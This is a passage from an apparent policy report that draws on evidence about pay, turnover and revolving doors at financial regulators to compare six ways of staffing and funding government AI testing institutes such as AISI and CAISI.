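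But regulators with a steady income still had trouble keeping staff. In 2013 turnover was 9.7% at the FCA and 11.7% at the PRA, where a quarter of those who resigned were high performers. The National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation* (2023) found that the FCA's turnover had exceeded 17% in each of two successive years. Because the FCA was also expanding, it had to recruit and train more than 2,000 people. Voluntary departures had since returned to their pre-pandemic level, but the FCA had too few cryptocurrency specialists, so it took longer than planned to register cryptocurrency firms. This is the closest parallel to AI testing in these audits, because a well-funded regulator could not find enough experts in a new and lucrative technology.

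A levy also helps only if the regulator can keep the money. In fiscal 2000 the SEC collected $2.27 billion in fees, six times its budget of $377 million. But Congress decided how much of it the SEC could spend, so the agency still had a staffing crisis.

### Whether paying regulators more changes their work

The audits describe what happened after pay changed. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of pay, and their results suggest that the form of a pay rise matters as much as its size.

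Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, matched the names on 3,178 SEC lawsuits to the pay records of 1,914 attorneys between 2002 and 2017. Attorneys apparently worked harder when they had more to gain from promotion, which raised pay by 23% on average. Those near the top of the range of possible gains were 11 percentage points more likely to bring cases than those near the bottom, and they brought more complex ones. In the published version, Kalmenovitz (2021) also linked stronger promotion incentives to tougher settlements.

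Better attorneys might have had better prospects, so much of the analysis compares people in the same office and grade in the same year. The best evidence on cause comes from the 2002 reform, when the SEC rounded each salary up to the nearest step on the new scale. Some people therefore got larger raises than others for reasons unrelated to their work, and those with larger raises had less to gain from promotion. Using only this variation, Kalmenovitz still found that stronger incentives went with more enforcement, though for a small group of attorneys.

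This is evidence for a career ladder, not for higher pay in general. AISI has such a ladder, with total pay rising by 12–29% from the middle of one pay level to the middle of the next, but it ends at £145,000. AI testing also has no good equivalent of a lawsuit count on which to base promotions. Promoting people for finding dangerous capabilities would tempt them to exaggerate, and promoting them for finishing tests would tempt them to stop early.

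Performance pay can also lead staff to leave. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) studies nine American financial regulators that replaced near-automatic pay rises with merit-based ones at various times between 1981 and 2006. It uses records on 30,000 employees to compare each agency that made the change with others that had not yet done so. Voluntary departures rose by 43–57%. An agency that normally lost 10% of its staff each year would therefore lose 14–16%.

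Part of the explanation is that the reforms made employees more productive, and so more attractive to private employers. Employees produced 75% more regulatory documents, and those who left got starting salaries 53–69% higher than people who left the comparison agencies. Pay also became less predictable, and many employees distrusted the appraisals. Those who had taken large pay cuts to join the government tended to stay, while those who had given up little were the most likely to leave. This is encouraging for AISI because its senior recruits from developers took large pay cuts.

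The causal claim is fairly strong, because the agencies changed their systems in different years and their turnover had not been diverging beforehand. A separate 2004 reform for senior federal executives had a similar effect. However, agencies often changed several things at once, which complicates the claim. The SEC, one of the nine, introduced merit pay together with a general pay increase, and its turnover then fell. This is consistent with the causal claim if the general increase kept more people than merit pay drove away. For CAISI, whose parent NIST already ties pay rises to performance, it would be safer to raise salaries without making more of that pay depend on an annual appraisal.

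### Lawyers who leave for industry

Regulators who hope for a job in industry might go easy on future employers, or they might work harder to impress them. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested both ideas on 336 SEC trial lawyers and 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

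On average, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been no softer in enforcement than the others. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of such experience, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages and somewhat more charges against chief executives in the lawyer's SEC cases. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did not differ systematically from their colleagues.

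These findings are correlations, and the best lawyers may both win more and get better offers, although the study tries to control for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. A larger problem is that the SEC does not publish the cases it decides not to bring, so the data would not show whether a lawyer had quietly dropped an investigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

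For AI testing, that gap is the main problem, because an evaluator who gives up on a test slightly early also leaves no trace. An SEC lawyer usually leaves for a law firm, which wants someone who can win cases, whereas an evaluator may leave for the company whose model they were testing. That company might still prefer the evaluator who found the most faults, since it needs to find faults before release. The SEC results make it reasonable to hope so, but they do not justify dropping conflict-of-interest rules.

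### Why AI may be a harder case

The SEC's pay rise closed a gap with other public agencies. Its leaders wrote that they could never match law firms' pay and should not try to. CAISI's staff have no similar grievance about other public bodies' pay, because AISI's top salary is about the same as theirs. CAISI's main pay gap is with developers, where the engineer in the earlier example earned 3.8 times as much before tax. A rise of 40% or 50% would leave most of that gap in place.

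AI institutes also recruit from a much smaller supply of people than the SEC did. In autumn 2001 the SEC could interview almost 500 final-year law students and reject most of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so few people have done that work, and any of those companies can outbid a government for a particular person. Those people also lose more by leaving, because a higher government salary does not replace their unvested shares.

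The SEC hoped that better pay would keep people for a year or two after they became fully productive. In AI, part of what an engineer knows will be out of date by then, so long service is worth less. But the speed of change in AI also makes slow reform more harmful, because a pay reform that took 14 years, as the SEC's did, would arrive long after the models it was meant to help test.

### Six ways to staff and fund AI testing

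The table compares six proposals by the gaps they would close. A levy on AI developers is included because it works in finance.

| Proposal | Pay gap | Budget gap | Computing gap | Dependence on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriations | Open unless pay rules change | Closes | Closes for open models | None added |
| Off-scale pay | Narrows | Widens if unfunded | Open | None added |
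| Secondments and short tours of duty | Narrows | Narrows if the lender pays | Open | High if developers lend the staff |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Open unless pay rules change | Closes | Closes for open models | Low if law fixes the amount |
| Private auditors assigned by a federal clearinghouse | Narrows | Narrows | Uncertain | Moderate while the fee is optional |
| Standards body funded by developers | Closes | Closes | Closes | High |

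Larger appropriations are the simplest option, and they keep company money out of testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued in their letter to Congress that NIST already has a reputation for impartial measurement and that companies widely use its guidance on AI risk. Public money also suits work that benefits everyone, such as designing better tests. But an agency with more money cannot always hire the experts it needs, as the SEC found when it failed to spend $120 million. More money for CAISI would quickly pay for computing and junior staff but would not by itself raise the cap on senior engineers' pay.

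Off-scale pay has the best record of the six approaches. The SEC and the banking regulators both used it for years without letting anyone they supervised pay their employees directly, and the SEC's ordinary turnover stayed low. Besides the size of the developers' offers, the main difficulty is fairness. SEC staff resented better-paid colleagues at other agencies, and a scheme limited to 15 experts, as in Obernolte's bill, could cause the same resentment within one small office. CAISI would do better with a moderate raise for all its technical staff and much higher salaries for a few jobs it has tried and failed to fill.

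Short tours of duty can attract people who would not give up a private career but might work for a government for two years, and they would bring current knowledge. In 2002, industry "fellows" made up a fifth of the senior attorneys in the SEC division that oversaw trading. The drawback is constant replacement. If everyone stays for two years and each replacement takes six months, the institute loses a quarter of its capacity, so short tours work best for a minority of posts. It also matters who lends the staff, because universities and national laboratories, unlike developers, have little stake in test results.

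A levy on developers could raise a lot of money at little cost to them. With a levy of 0.1% on computing spending, Anthropic would pay about $40 million a year at its recent rate of spending, and OpenAI would pay about $50 million on its plans for 2026. The total would be slightly more than AISI's budget for 2025/26. It also seems fair for companies to pay to have their products checked, as British financial firms do. But a levy on frontier developers might have only five payers, compared with about 50,000 for the FCA. Each would provide a large share of the budget, so the institute would suffer if one of them failed, moved or fought the charge in court. A levy based on spending would also give testers a financial interest in the industry's growth. Parliament or Congress could limit these risks by fixing the charge in law and guaranteeing the institute's budget if receipts fell short.

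Private auditors would not be bound by government pay scales. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers. An opt-in industry fee would fund the system. They argue that recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private testers rather than do all the testing itself. The plan's best feature is the neutral assignment of auditors, who would have less reason to please developers than the outside evaluators that developers now pick for themselves.

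The plan's weak point is that the fee is optional. A developer that disliked the auditors' findings could stop paying, and the others might then ask why they should continue. The clearinghouse would also need experts to judge whether auditors were competent, and it could offer them only the pay Congress allowed. It would compete with auditing firms for the same small pool of people, as the new audit regulator competed with the SEC for accountants in 2003. Unless the number of evaluators grew, the plan could leave CAISI weaker.

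Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to test AI models. In an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said it should be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers, is funded by them and is supervised by the SEC. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Later, models would have to pass the tests before release in the United States. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

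This proposal is the only one of the six that could close all three gaps quickly. SiliconANGLE reported that private companies would supply most of the computing and technical talent, which governments lack. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, and no appropriation could have produced a comparable institution in that time. The body might also get better access to models, because developers would have helped design it.

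The body Hassabis proposes would depend on developers more than any of the alternatives would, because developers would provide its money, its machines and many of its staff. A few companies acting together could withhold what it needs to operate. FINRA faces less of this danger because it has thousands of members and doesn't depend much on any one of them. Government supervision would help only if the supervisor could tell a good test from a bad one, which would require its own expert staff. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, Hassabis would have the body work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on testing. Some government scientists would therefore see the work at first hand, and they would be a real check if they could rerun tests on government machines and publish a disagreement.

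Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency with the power from its first day to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would not need developers' goodwill to get access or to act on what it found. But it would have to hire evaluators on government pay, and Anthropic and its competitors want the same people.
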